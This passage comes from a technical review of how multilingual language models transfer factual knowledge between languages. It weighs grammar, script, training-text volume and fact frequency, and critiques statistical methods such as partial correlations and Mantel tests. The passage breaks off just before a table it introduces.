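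These groups overlap heavily, since most of the European languages are also Indo-European and use the Latin script. Ai and colleagues explain the geographic effect by common culture and vocabulary, but they cite Zhao and colleagues for this, so it is not independent support. A narrower, more informative comparison would be between Finnish, Hungarian, Estonian and Basque, which are European, and Indonesian, Malay, Vietnamese and Cebuano, which are not. All eight are in the dataset and use the Latin script, and none is Indo-European. If the European group still did better after adjusting for the amount of training text, geography would be a more convincing explanation.

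Researchers could also sort the facts by region. If Indonesian and Vietnamese agree because people write about the same subjects in both, they should agree especially often on facts about Southeast Asia, and no more often than other pairs on facts about Brazilian footballers. An advantage from shared words should be the same for every region, provided the two languages' spellings of names are equally similar across regions.

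### Parsing, topics and arithmetic

Grammatical similarity between two languages predicts some other abilities much better than it predicts factual agreement. Blaschke and colleagues trained models on a task in one language and tested them in another, using 263 languages from 33 families. The two grammatical tasks were labelling each word's part of speech and parsing, which means working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. The third task was identifying a sentence's topic, for which they compared models that received short sequences of letters, romanized letters, or vectors from mBERT.

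For each test language, they correlated a model's score with the similarity between the test language and the training language. These are the averages for the best predictors:

| Task | Best predictor | Correlation | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Syntax (lang2vec) | 0.57 | Syntax (Grambank, another database), 0.42 |
| Word classes | Syntax (lang2vec) | 0.37 | Shared words, 0.33 |
| Topics, original letters | Shared three-letter sequences | 0.65 | Shared characters and similar basic words, both 0.49 |
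| Topics, romanized | Similar basic words | 0.61 | Shared three-letter sequences and relatedness, both 0.55 |
| Topics, mBERT vectors | Shared characters | 0.27 | none strong |

The last three rows have the same task and sentences but different predictors, so the form of the input matters as well as the task. Models given only letters depend on shared letters. For models given mBERT's vectors, mBERT's pretraining languages mattered more. Accuracy was 68.3% when mBERT's pretraining data included both the training and test languages, 46.5% when it included only the test language, and 36.1% when it included only the training language.

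These figures are not directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. Blaschke and colleagues compared different training languages for the same test language, so a language in which every model does badly could not distort the result. Qi and colleagues pooled all pairs, so differences in accuracy between languages can affect the correlation. Blaschke and colleagues also calculated their own similarities instead of using lang2vec's faulty ones. Some of the difference between 0.57 for parsing and about 0.2 for facts may therefore come from these differences in method.

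Even for parsing, grammar is only slightly better than family relationship as a guide to choosing a training language. A parser trained on the language with the most similar syntax would score on average 7 percentage points below one trained on the best possible language, and a parser trained on the closest relative would score 8 points below. Unrelated languages sometimes have similar grammar, but close relatives nearly always do, so the two methods often pick equally good languages.

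*Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ng, Rifandi and colleagues, 2026) compared six distances on ten tasks and found that none was best for all of them. On one test of topic classification with XLM-R, choosing the closest relative as the training language was the best method, with a loss of 23.9% compared with the best choice. On another topic classification test, it was the worst method, with a loss of 63.1%, while geography was the best, at 39.1%. For parsing, similarity of basic words worked better than typological distance. A ranking of properties from one set of languages and questions may therefore not hold for another, including in factual tests.

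*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect of distance on models' arithmetic. Native speakers translated 100 school-level word problems into 14 languages besides English, using local names, units and currencies. The researchers generated 20 versions of each problem and tested open models on all of them. In a regression that also includes the amount of web text in each language, grammatical distance from English has a coefficient of −0.25. A model that solves 70% of problems in one language would be expected to solve about 65% in a language one standard deviation grammatically further from English. The effect was no smaller in larger models.

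It is unclear how much of the effect comes from grammar. Tokenizers split text in distant languages into more pieces, and the correlation between distance and the number of pieces was 0.8. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that their distance measure captures both grammar and tokenization. Some answers were also marked wrong because the model did not put them in a box as instructed. Models followed this instruction 94.5% of the time in German but 77.1% in Marathi.

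Enevoldsen and colleagues also checked which numbers appeared in the models' working. The coefficient for distance was −0.08 for picking out the numbers in the problem, −0.15 for intermediate results and −0.25 for the final answer. The first coefficient was not significant, which suggests that the main effect of unfamiliar grammar is not to make the problems hard to read. But picking out numbers is an easy test of reading, because a model can copy "three" and "five" from a problem and still misunderstand who has how many apples.

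### Why a name may need less grammar

A model could complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa" from the words "capital" and "Canada" alone, ignoring their order. A parser has to identify the subject, and if it has learned from English that subjects come before verbs, it will make mistakes in Malagasy, where they come after. Arithmetic word problems fall between these two tasks in how much they depend on word order. "Anna gives Ben three apples" and "Ben gives Anna three apples" contain the same words but lead to different answers, so the model has to use word order in English, or case endings in a language that marks the giver with them.

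Some factual questions also depend on grammar. "Which company bought Instagram?" and "Which company did Instagram buy?" differ mainly in who did the buying. BMLAMA's short templates and lists of candidate answers rarely pose this difficulty, so grammar could matter more for the questions people ask than Qi's correlations suggest.

The most direct comparison would test factual recall and arithmetic in the same model and languages, with the same measure of grammatical distance and statistical method. The test could also easily shuffle the words of each question. If factual recall depends little on grammar, shuffling should reduce accuracy much less on facts than on arithmetic.

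An experiment could also change grammar alone. Gaber and colleagues put English words into Arabic text, but this could not isolate the effect of grammar because the invented names probably had different tokens too. A cleaner experiment would use two copies of English with the same tokens and rearrange one into Kazakh word order, with the verb last and adpositions after the noun. Researchers could then teach a model invented facts in ordinary English and ask about them in the rearranged copy. If recall depended only on the words, it would be almost as good in the rearranged copy as in ordinary English.

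## Amount of training text and frequency of the fact

Kazakh's verb-final word order is the same for every model, but its resource size depends on what text developers collect and how often they repeat it. When applied to the transfer of facts between languages, the term "resource size" conflates three different quantities.

Suppose a model learned the name of the architect of a chapel in a small Catalan town from Catalan text, and a user asks about it in Chinese. The amount of Catalan text in the training data affects how well the model learned from that passage. The amount of Chinese text affects how well it interprets the question and writes the architect's name. Whether the model was exposed to the fact at all in either language depends on how many documents in that language mention the chapel and its architect together. There may be no such document in Chinese, even though there is far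 more Chinese text than Catalan text.

Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, compared total volume with local coverage. They took multiple-choice questions written in Chinese, Korean and Arabic, mostly about factual knowledge, and translated them into English with Google Translate. The table shows how many percentage points better each model did in the original language than in English:

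| Model | Chinese | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | +10.4 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.9 | +7.5 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.8 | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +6.0 | +3.3 | −4.9 |

English has far more training text than any of these languages, yet the models answered less accurately in English in 10 of the 12 comparisons, probably because people have written about these subjects mainly in the local language. Translation errors may account for some of the difference, but accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.2 points, when Kang and Kim asked in English and told the models to think in the local language. At least a small part of the gap therefore comes from knowledge that the models recall more easily in the local language.

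### Estimating how much text a model has read

Most developers do not publish how much text in each language they train their models on, so researchers use substitutes. A common one is the language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the figures that Kang and Kim use, Chinese has 5.27%, Korean 0.76% and Arabic 0.68%. Another substitute is the number of articles in the language's Wikipedia.

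A language's share of web text can be a badly wrong estimate of its share of training text, because developers change the mix. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained some of their models on 420 languages with a sampling rule that evens out the differences. English made up 5% of the training text, and German and Icelandic 1.42% each, although the web has vastly more German than Icelandic. Evening out the mix also means repeating text in small languages. Hindi and Swahili showed diminishing returns there once text was repeated, so token counts that include repeats overstate the amount of information in the training text.

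Article counts can also be misleading. The Cebuano Wikipedia is one of the largest in the world by number of articles because a computer program wrote most of them.

BLOOM answers questions considerably better than chance even in languages it does not support, and Qi and colleagues suggest that its training data accidentally included some text in those languages. When they restricted the analysis to supported languages, the correlation between vocabulary overlap and RankC in BLOOM-3b rose from 0.49 to 0.79 in the 17-language set, although only 21 pairs remained, and from 0.61 to 0.75 in the 53-language set. Shared tokens probably contribute little to shared knowledge when the training data contains very little text in one of the languages.

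### From one language to a pair

Vocabulary overlap belongs to a pair of languages, but the amount of text belongs to each language separately. To use it as a predictor of agreement, a researcher has to combine two amounts into one number. The table shows three ways of doing this, with made-up amounts in billions of tokens:

| Language pair | Amounts | Minimum | Product | Smaller divided by larger |
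|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and German | 100 and 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Spanish and Greek | 100 and 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Greek and Hungarian | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 | 1 |

The minimum of the two languages' values makes sense if the weaker language limits agreement, whatever the stronger one is. The product makes sense if the model learns every fact separately in each language, because the chance of answering correctly in both is then the product of the two accuracies. The ratio makes sense if the model answers correctly in the stronger language whenever it does in the weaker one, because correct-answer overlap is then the smaller accuracy divided by the larger. A study could find a strong effect with one of these measures and none with another.

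All three give the same value in both directions, so a researcher who wants to test whether a fact transfers more easily from Spanish to Greek than from Greek to Spanish has to enter the amounts of text in the source and target languages as separate variables. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of pairs, because 17 languages form 136 pairs but provide only 17 amounts of text.

### Counting mentions of a fact

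If developers publish the training text, researchers can count how often each fact appears. Liu and colleagues did this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* for OLMo 1.7 7B, an open model trained on Dolma, a public and mostly English text collection. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages on about 120 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The last checkpoint had been trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The facts cover 12 relations, including capital, continent, religion and place of birth, and each prompt began with three solved examples.

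For each fact and language, Liu and colleagues counted the documents in Dolma that contain both the subject's name and the object's name. If two languages spell both names the same way, they get the same count. "France" and "Paris", for example, have the same count in French as in English, and most of those documents are probably English. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without facts whose names were identical in another test language, which removed about a fifth of the French facts. The results were much the same. The count may also miss inflected names, such as "Parizhe", the form of "Paris" used in the Russian for "in Paris".

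The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was weak after 10,000 training steps, had reached 0.95 after 30,000, and was 0.93 at the last checkpoint. The model either recalls a single fact or does not, so these probabilities must be averages over facts of similar frequency. Such averages can follow frequency closely even if frequency is a poor predictor of whether the model recalls a particular fact.

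Liu and colleagues tested this too. For each language, they chose the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed. The table gives their results, excluding identically spelled facts. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows the accuracy of guessing "recalled" for every fact in English, French and Spanish, and "missed" for every fact in the other languages.

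| Language | Facts recalled | Threshold (documents) | Recalled but below threshold | Threshold rule right | Same verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 210 of 1,197 | 3,485 | 209 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Greek | 194 of 1,166 | 483 | 190 | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| Chinese | 313 of 1,192 | 502 | 296 | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| Russian | 336 of 1,084 | 201 | 319 | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Turkish | 396 of 1,057 | 3,068 | 369 | 63.6% | 62.5% |
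| French | 570 of 943 | 19 | 134 | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Spanish | 497 of 933 | 5 | 106 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| English | 747 of 914 | 108 | 7 | 82.2% | 81.7% |

The threshold rule is hardly better than predicting the same outcome for every fact. In Arabic, only one fact reaches the threshold, so the rule predicts that OLMo will miss every other fact. Liu and colleagues describe frequency as a strong predictor for many languages, and suggest that the rule does worse in Latin-script languages because many rare facts transfer from English. A simpler explanation is that OLMo recalls closer to half of the facts in these languages, and predicting the same outcome for every fact is least accurate when the split is even.

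Frequency still matters. In Chinese, OLMo recalled 17 of the 24 facts above the frequency threshold but only 296 of the 1,168 below it. Gaber and colleagues provide better evidence that frequency causes better recall, because they controlled how often each invented fact appeared. In their single-language models, accuracy was near chance for facts that never appeared and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances. Frequency in the source language also matters. Oji and colleagues found more transfer to Persian for subjects that were common in English, even after removing Persian mentions of those subjects.

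### Rare facts that the model recalls anyway

Nearly all of OLMo's correct answers in Arabic, Greek and Chinese are to facts below the frequency threshold, so frequent mentions in those languages can't explain them. Liu and colleagues attribute them mainly to transfer from English, where most of the facts are common.

Many of these answers belong to relations with few possible objects, such as continent and religion. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that widely used names transfer easily. Guessing would also produce this pattern, since a continent picked at random will often be right. Accuracy in Arabic was almost zero for place of birth, which is hard to guess.

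A comparison of OLMo's internal states offers some support for transfer. Liu and colleagues measured how similar the states were for a question and its English version. Among rare facts whose answers are spelled differently in the two languages, the similarity after about 50,000 training steps was higher for those the model recalled than for those it missed. But they did not compare facts within the same relation, so the difference could come from the type of question, such as whether it asks about a continent or a birthplace. The similarity also kept rising for facts the model never learned to recall.

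The rare facts that OLMo recalled covered a wider range of relations, including citizenship, in Latin-script languages than in languages with other scripts. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean stopped rising before step 2,000, and Greek also levelled off early, while Spanish, French, Catalan and Turkish continued to improve. Script fits these results better than language family does, because Greek is related to English and Turkish is not. Volume may explain part of the pattern, since French and Spanish are well represented in Dolma. Gaber and colleagues call the study's setting confounded for this kind of reason, since the study did not vary script and frequency separately.

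Agreement with English closely followed accuracy in the other language throughout training, because OLMo nearly always answered a question correctly in English if it did so in the other language. In a mostly English model, correct-answer overlap with English is therefore roughly accuracy in the other language divided by accuracy in English, which is about 0.2 for Arabic. Ranking languages by their agreement with English would mostly rank them by accuracy.

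### Scoring transfer from training loss

Longpre and colleagues measured how much text in one language helps a model learn another. Their outcome is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. They trained a model with two billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone and recorded its loss. They then trained a second model on equal amounts of the source and target languages and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. With *d* for the first number of tokens and *d*′ for the second, the score is

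$$\text{transfer}(s \to t) = -\frac{d' - 2d}{d} = 2 - \frac{d'}{d}$$

If the source text makes no difference, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the source text has hindered learning of the target language, and the score is −0.5.

The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Sharing a language family also raised the score, but by less. If these averages are on the formula's scale, they correspond to about 94 and 100 billion tokens, so most second languages slowed the model down, and a shared script reduced the slowdown.

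Longpre and colleagues present scores for 1,444 combinations of 38 languages, but they measured only about 90, all among ten languages with moderate or large amounts of text. They predicted the rest from an experiment that needed less compute, in which they trained a 420-language model further on one language and measured the loss in the others. The predictions matched the measured scores well (R² of 0.85), but this could be checked only for pairs among those ten languages. The finding that Urdu and Pashto hinder every other language is therefore an extrapolation, as is the surprising finding that Hebrew is among the five best source languages for 11 of 30 targets. Six of the ten measured languages use the Latin script and the others have almost no script in common, so the pairs that share a script are again mostly pairs of Latin-script languages.

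Loss is also a poor measure of factual knowledge. Most of it depends on grammar and common words, and a model can improve at these without learning facts such as who designed a particular chapel. In experiments by Gaber and colleagues, adding Arabic text slightly improved a small model's prediction of English, but almost no facts transferred between the two languages. The *ATLAS* scores could therefore rank language pairs quite differently from a test of factual recall.

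### Why transfer is often not reciprocal

Longpre and colleagues found that how much one language helps another does not reliably predict how much the second helps the first. The correlation between the scores in the two directions was −0.11. The scores were similar in both directions for closely related pairs such as French and Spanish, but very different for Russian and Vietnamese.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the score from *s* to *t* is the sum of three parts: how useful *s* is as a source for any language (*a*), how much *t* gains from any source (*b*), and how similar the two languages are (*c*). If the parts otherwise vary independently between languages, the covariance between the two directions is

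$$\text{Var}(c) + 2\,\text{Cov}(a, b)$$

Similarity is the same in both directions, so it makes the scores for the two directions more alike. If useful sources tend to gain little themselves, Cov(*a*, *b*) is negative, which makes the scores less alike. English, for example, is among the five best sources for 19 of 30 target languages, but gains less from other languages than they gain from it. The two effects can cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even though similarity matters.

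RankC and correct-answer overlap are the same in both directions, so they cannot show whether one language helps the other more. Gaber and colleagues use a measure that can differ by direction, the relative value of a mention in another language. When they rewrote Arabic with English tokens, a mention in Arabic was worth 17.9% of an English one for questions in English, but a mention in English was worth only 7.3% of an Arabic one for questions in Arabic. Each language had half of the training tokens, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference. They point out that nearly all the tokens in the rewritten Arabic also occur in English, while many English tokens never occur in the rewritten Arabic.

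### Examples in low-resource languages

In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite of what the amount of text available in each language would suggest. They tested six models with up to four billion parameters. Each prompt contained four solved examples of a task in one language, followed by a new problem in another. Across seven tasks and 18 languages, results were 0.12 standard deviations better with examples in low-resource languages than with examples in high-resource ones. They divided the languages into only two groups, based on their share of Common Crawl.

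Philippy and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.93 between how well a language works for examples and how well models solve problems in it. Much of this could come from how they calculated it. They scored each source language by its average result across all the other target languages. Suppose the language of the examples made no difference, and a model always scored 80% on English problems, 70% on Spanish and 40% on Telugu. English would get a source score of 55%, the average of Spanish and Telugu, while Telugu would get 75%. The correlation would be exactly −1. If the comparison of high- and low-resource languages also left out same-language pairs, it would have the same bias.

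Some of their other results don't have this problem. English was the worst language for examples in about 16% of cases, compared with about 9% expected by chance, so it does seem to be a relatively poor choice for examples in these small models.

This result is consistent with the evidence that models learn more facts from languages with more text, because the examples show a model what kind of answer to give but do not add the missing fact to its weights. The result is evidence against the broader assumption that a language with a lot of text is the best source for every purpose.

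### Model size

Although a larger model can store more from the same text, size had little effect on agreement between languages in the BLOOM models that Qi and colleagues tested. From 560 million to 3 billion parameters, average RankC rose by two points and accuracy by five. From 3 billion to 7.1 billion, RankC rose by about one more point and accuracy by about two. Qi and colleagues suggest that inconsistency may persist in very large models.

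BLOOM supports only seven of the 17 test languages. Between the smallest and largest of these models, accuracy rose by an average of 12.5 points in those seven languages and 2.6 points in the other ten. At least one language is unsupported in 115 of the 136 pairs, so average RankC mostly reflects pairs in which models of every size had little training text for at least one language. RankC may have risen much more for pairs of supported languages.

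Later studies disagree about the effect of size, partly because they measure different things:

- Liu and colleagues, in their study of matching names, report that consistency rose from 0.35 in Gemma 1B to 0.64 in Gemma 12B.
- Guo and colleagues found that larger models transferred more newly taught facts in every model family, with diminishing returns. Size helped clearly for films and sports, but little for music, where even small models did well.
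- Ai and colleagues found only a limited gain. For dissimilar languages, a larger model's answers became more consistent from the middle layers onwards, but a bottleneck remained in the last layer.
- Gaber and colleagues found that the value of a mention in the other language rose only slightly with size for English and Arabic. When Arabic used English tokens, it did not rise at all, and was still 12.5% at 7 billion parameters.

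Gaber and colleagues argue that languages have been reported to converge in larger models because those models learn better in general. Their measure accounts for this, unlike consistency scores such as those for Gemma.

Piratla and colleagues published ECLeKTic results that allow a rough check on stronger models. The share of questions answered correctly in both languages was 21.9 points higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-5 mini, which is presumably much smaller. If GPT-5 had only matched GPT-5 mini's transfer score of 72%, the gap would still have been 17.7 points. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from knowing more facts in the source language, and the rest from recalling a larger proportion of them in the other languages.

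## Separating the factors statistically

Languages with a common ancestor also tend to share other properties, such as script and vocabulary. With enough language pairs, statistical methods can partly separate the effects of these properties, but the result depends on assumptions about which property influences which.

### Which property influences which

How closely two languages are related affects most of the other properties. Spanish and Portuguese, for example, inherited thousands of similar words from Latin, along with its alphabet. Script in turn limits how many similar words can have the same tokens, so Hindi and Urdu share few tokens despite having many similar words.

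Geography influences what people write about. It also influences vocabulary, because neighbours borrow each other's words. *Global-scale phylogenetic linguistic inference from lexical resources* (2018) compares word lists from 500 languages and reports that vocabulary tends to differ more between languages that are geographically farther apart, up to at least 4,000 km.

Resource size affects accuracy, and therefore how often a model's answers in two languages match. It also affects measured vocabulary overlap, which tends to be too high for languages with little text.

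A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. In a study of the effect of a shared script, relatedness is a confounder, since related languages often have the same script and would have similar words even if their scripts differed. Vocabulary overlap is a mediator, because a shared script helps partly by allowing shared tokens. Researchers should normally hold confounders fixed and let mediators vary.

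| Question | Hold fixed | Leave free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Do related languages agree more? | geography, resource size | script, vocabulary overlap |
| Do they agree more for reasons other than shared words? | geography, resource size, script, vocabulary overlap | grammar |
| Does a shared script help? | relatedness, geography, resource size | vocabulary overlap |
| Do shared tokens help? | relatedness, script, geography, resource size | |
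| Do neighbouring languages agree more? | relatedness, resource size | subject matter, borrowed words |

Bandarkar and colleagues, for example, found no significant effect of language family in a regression that held script fixed. That result excludes any benefit related languages get from sharing a script, so it doesn't answer the question in the first row.

Dropping languages from a study can also create a misleading correlation. Suppose a researcher keeps only languages in which a model answers at least half the questions correctly. A language can reach that level because the model was trained on a lot of text in it, or because it is close to English and facts transfer easily. Languages in the sample with little training text will therefore tend to be close to English. Closeness to English and amount of training text would then be negatively correlated in the sample, even if they were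 unrelated among languages in general.

### A partial correlation

The simplest way to hold a property fixed is a partial correlation. It measures how strongly two properties go together after removing what a straight-line fit on a third can explain. If *x* is relatedness, *y* is consistency and *z* is vocabulary overlap, the formula is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

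For XLM-RoBERTa-large and 17 languages, Qi and colleagues report that RankC has a correlation of 0.42 with relatedness and 0.80 with vocabulary overlap on the test questions. They don't report the correlation between relatedness and overlap, so the values in the left column below are assumptions:

| Relatedness and overlap (assumed) | Relatedness and RankC, overlap fixed | Overlap and RankC, relatedness fixed |
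|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | −0.33 | 0.78 |

With an assumed correlation of 0.5 between relatedness and vocabulary overlap, the partial correlation for relatedness is (0.42 − 0.5 × 0.80) / 0.52 = 0.04. With 0.3, it is 0.18 / 0.57 = 0.31, so most of the original 0.42 remains. With 0.7, it is negative, which means related languages would be less consistent than unrelated ones with the same overlap. Vocabulary overlap keeps nearly all of its correlation in every case. The published figures therefore support a role for overlap but don't show whether relatedness adds anything to it.

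Even if the partial correlation were known to be 0.04, it would have two possible explanations. Relatedness might matter a great deal, but only because it leads languages to share words. Or it might not matter at all, and merely be common among pairs that share words for other reasons, such as borrowing. Only the assumption that descent shapes vocabulary, and not the other way round, favours the first explanation.

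If overlap is measured imprecisely, holding the measure fixed removes only part of overlap's influence. Suppose that relatedness affects consistency only through overlap, with correlations of 0.6 between relatedness and true overlap and 0.8 between true overlap and consistency. If 30% of the variation in measured overlap were noise, relatedness would still have a partial correlation of 0.22 with consistency, despite having no separate effect. Such imprecision is a realistic concern, since Gaber and colleagues found that two sets of shared tokens with the same overlap by the formula can differ clearly in how much they help.

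The formula can also test a proposed confounder. For *Multi-SimLex* (2020), Vulić, Ponti and colleagues had native speakers of 12 languages rate how similar 1,888 word pairs are in meaning. Languages with similar grammar had similar ratings (0.649), and so did languages spoken near each other (0.647). Vulić and colleagues doubt that grammar affects such ratings, and suggest that geography influences both. This is plausible, since grammar varies by region. *Exploring language relations through syntactic distances and geographic proximity* (2024) reports an association of 0.447 between grammatical and geographical distance, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and also captures curved relationships.

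However, for geography to explain the whole correlation with grammar, its own correlation with grammar would have to be 0.649/0.647, which is impossible because it is slightly more than 1. If these correlations are accurate, geographical distance as measured can't be the full explanation. But they may well be inaccurate, since they are based on only 12 languages, and distance on a map is a poor measure of how much contact two groups of speakers have had.

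### Counting pairs or counting languages

A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real relationship. The usual calculation assumes that the observations are independent, but each of the 53 languages in the larger test set appears in 52 of the 1,378 pairs. If a model is bad at Greek, the calculation counts the low consistency of all 52 pairs with Greek as separate pieces of evidence.

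An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the consistency of a pair is just the sum of one number for each language, and so is the property that a researcher wants to test. The logarithm of the product of two languages' amounts of text is a property of this kind. The correlation over the 1,378 pairs is then exactly equal to the correlation over the 53 languages, so the pairs add no information. The last column below gives the p-value for 53 observations, calculated from the correlations that Qi and colleagues report for XLM-RoBERTa-large:

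| Property | Correlation with RankC | Published p-value (1,378 pairs) | p-value for 53 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap (Flores text) | 0.63 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁶ | below 0.00001 |
| Relatedness | 0.28 | 5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.04 |
| Syntax | 0.22 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.11 |
| Geography | 0.21 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.13 |

The right column probably understates how much independent information the pairs provide, because the consistency of Russian and Ukrainian depends on more than how unusual each language is separately. But it also treats Russian, Ukrainian and Czech as three independent observations, which overstates how much information the languages provide. Vocabulary overlap is easily significant on either count. The evidence for syntax and geography is much weaker than the published p-values suggest.

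### Shuffling the languages

The Mantel test allows for the fact that pairs share languages. Nathan Mantel introduced it in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Applied to consistency, it has four steps:

1. Put the RankC scores of all pairs in one table, with a row and a column for each language, and the vocabulary overlaps in another. Calculate the correlation between the two tables.
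2. Shuffle the language labels of one table. Greek might receive all of Hungarian's overlaps, and Hungarian all of Thai's.
3. Calculate the correlation again, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
4. Count how often a shuffled table gives a correlation at least as strong as the original. That share is the p-value.

Because a language's values move together, an unusual language remains unusual after the shuffle and affects just as many pairs as before.

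This can reverse a conclusion. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) studied how the open model XGLM-1.7B represents grammar in 17 languages (272 ordered pairs). For each language, Rahbar trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to distinguish sentences with correct verb agreement from sentences with errors. This gave a direction in the model's internal space that separates the two. Rahbar then added one language's direction to the model's states while the model processed another language, and measured how much this increased the model's preference for the correct sentences.

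This worked better than adding random directions of the same size in 223 of the 272 ordered pairs. The advantage seemed to shrink with grammatical distance, with a correlation of −0.22. Treating the ordered pairs as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006, but shuffling the languages gave 0.155, so a trend this strong would often occur by chance.

Another result from the same study passed the shuffle test but may depend on four languages. A classifier trained on one language did worse on another the further apart the two were, with a correlation of −0.66 and a p-value of 0.0001. Classifiers trained on Hindi, Urdu, Turkish or Arabic did no better than chance even on their own language, and these languages are among the furthest from the rest. Without them, the correlation was −0.47. When Rahbar repeatedly resampled the remaining languages, the 95% interval ran from −0.77 to +0.18, which includes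 zero.

Leaving out the four languages also narrows the range of distances, which would weaken the correlation anyway, so Rahbar concludes that the design can't separate distance from classifier quality. A study of factual consistency faces the same difficulty if the model answers worst in the languages furthest from English.

### Where the Mantel test fails

The Mantel test can still find relationships that don't exist. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables at 50 places on a map, with each variable clustered so that nearby places had similar values. A test at the 5% level should find a relationship in 5% of such pairs, but with the strongest clustering they tried, the rate was 25–40%, and with 200 places it reached 55%. They also tested real elevations at 196 places in Cameroon against simulated values with the degree of clustering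 that an earlier study had found for a parasitic infection there. The false-positive rate was 27.5%.

The shuffle causes this problem. If grammar and consistency both cluster by language family for unrelated reasons, they can easily line up by chance, because a few large families determine the result. Shuffling breaks up the clusters in one of the tables by giving, for example, Russian's grammar to Thai and Czech's to Swahili. The shuffled tables then produce weaker correlations than two clustered but unrelated properties would, so the observed correlation looks unusual when it isn't. Guillot and Rousset state that properties that follow a family tree have the same problem as properties that vary across a map.

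The partial Mantel test, which is meant to solve this by controlling for a third table such as geographical distance, failed at nearly the same rate in the simulations. Removing a linear effect of distance leaves most of the clustering in place, and the shuffle still destroys it.

*Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) leaves out one individual at a time and recalculates the partial correlation, instead of shuffling. A researcher could do the same with languages, but leaving out only Ukrainian would change little if Russian remained. Leaving out whole language families would be a stricter check.

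The test can also miss real relationships. Nguyen and Eisenstein (2016), in *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation*, point out that even a dialect word whose use changes perfectly steadily from east to west doesn't give a perfect correlation, because north-south distance doesn't affect its use. This objection matters less for consistency, which is itself a property of pairs, and Nguyen and Eisenstein accept the test where distances are the main object of study.

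### An effect for each language in the pair

Another approach gives each language its own term in a regression. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, used this method to compare how mBERT and XLM-R arrange 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. For each language, they measured how similar the model's vectors were for every two concepts, such as "hand" and "stone". They then measured how differently two languages ordered these similarities. In simplified form, their regression for each group of concepts is

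$$d_{ij} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{geo}}\, g_{ij} + \beta_{\text{gen}}\, r_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_i + u_j) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *d* is the difference between languages *i* and *j*, *g* is their geographical distance, *r* is how distantly related they are, and ε is the unexplained remainder. If a model represents Greek unusually overall, the term *u* for Greek accounts for the effect on all 80 of its pairs, so that effect doesn't distort the estimates for geography or relatedness.

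With geography held fixed, word meanings differed more between more distantly related languages, in all four groups of concepts and in both models. Geography had a consistent effect only on the group that includes time, colours, numbers and material culture. Increasing geographical distance by one standard deviation raised the difference by 0.011 in mBERT and 0.008 in XLM-R, against an average difference of about 0.9. This fits the idea that geography affects what people write about, but the effect is tiny, and the study measures word meanings, not facts.

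Wang and colleagues estimated how closely languages are related from the similarity of their basic words. Some of these words may also be among the study's 196 concepts, so the result for relatedness may partly reflect shared vocabulary. The regression also treats the language terms as independent of one another, so it does not account for clusters of related languages.

If each language's term can take any value, the terms absorb every property that is a sum of one number per language. One such property is the logarithm of the product of the two languages' amounts of text, so a researcher could not estimate the effect of resource size measured this way. One solution is to treat the language terms as random effects, which assumes that they follow a bell curve around the values that the measured properties predict. A regression that combines random effects with ordinary coefficients, called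 fixed effects, is a mixed-effects model.

### Variation between languages and between models

In their study of arithmetic, Enevoldsen and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to separate the difficulty of a language from the weaknesses of particular models in it. If π is the probability that model *m* solves version *i* of problem *t* in language *l*, their equation is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{mlti}}{1-\pi_{mlti}} = \mathbf{x}_{ml}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta} + u_{\text{family}} + u_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{variant}} + u_{\text{language}} + u_{\text{problem}} + u_{\text{model} \times \text{language}}$$

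The left side is the log-odds of solving the problem. The vector **x** contains the measured properties, such as model size, amount of web text and grammatical distance from English, and **β** contains their coefficients. Each *u* is a random effect. "Family" here means a series of related AI models, such as Qwen 3, and "variant" indicates whether a model's step-by-step reasoning is switched on or off.

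The table shows how much variation each random effect still has to account for after the measured properties have done their part. The last column converts one standard deviation into the change in accuracy for a model that would otherwise solve half the problems:

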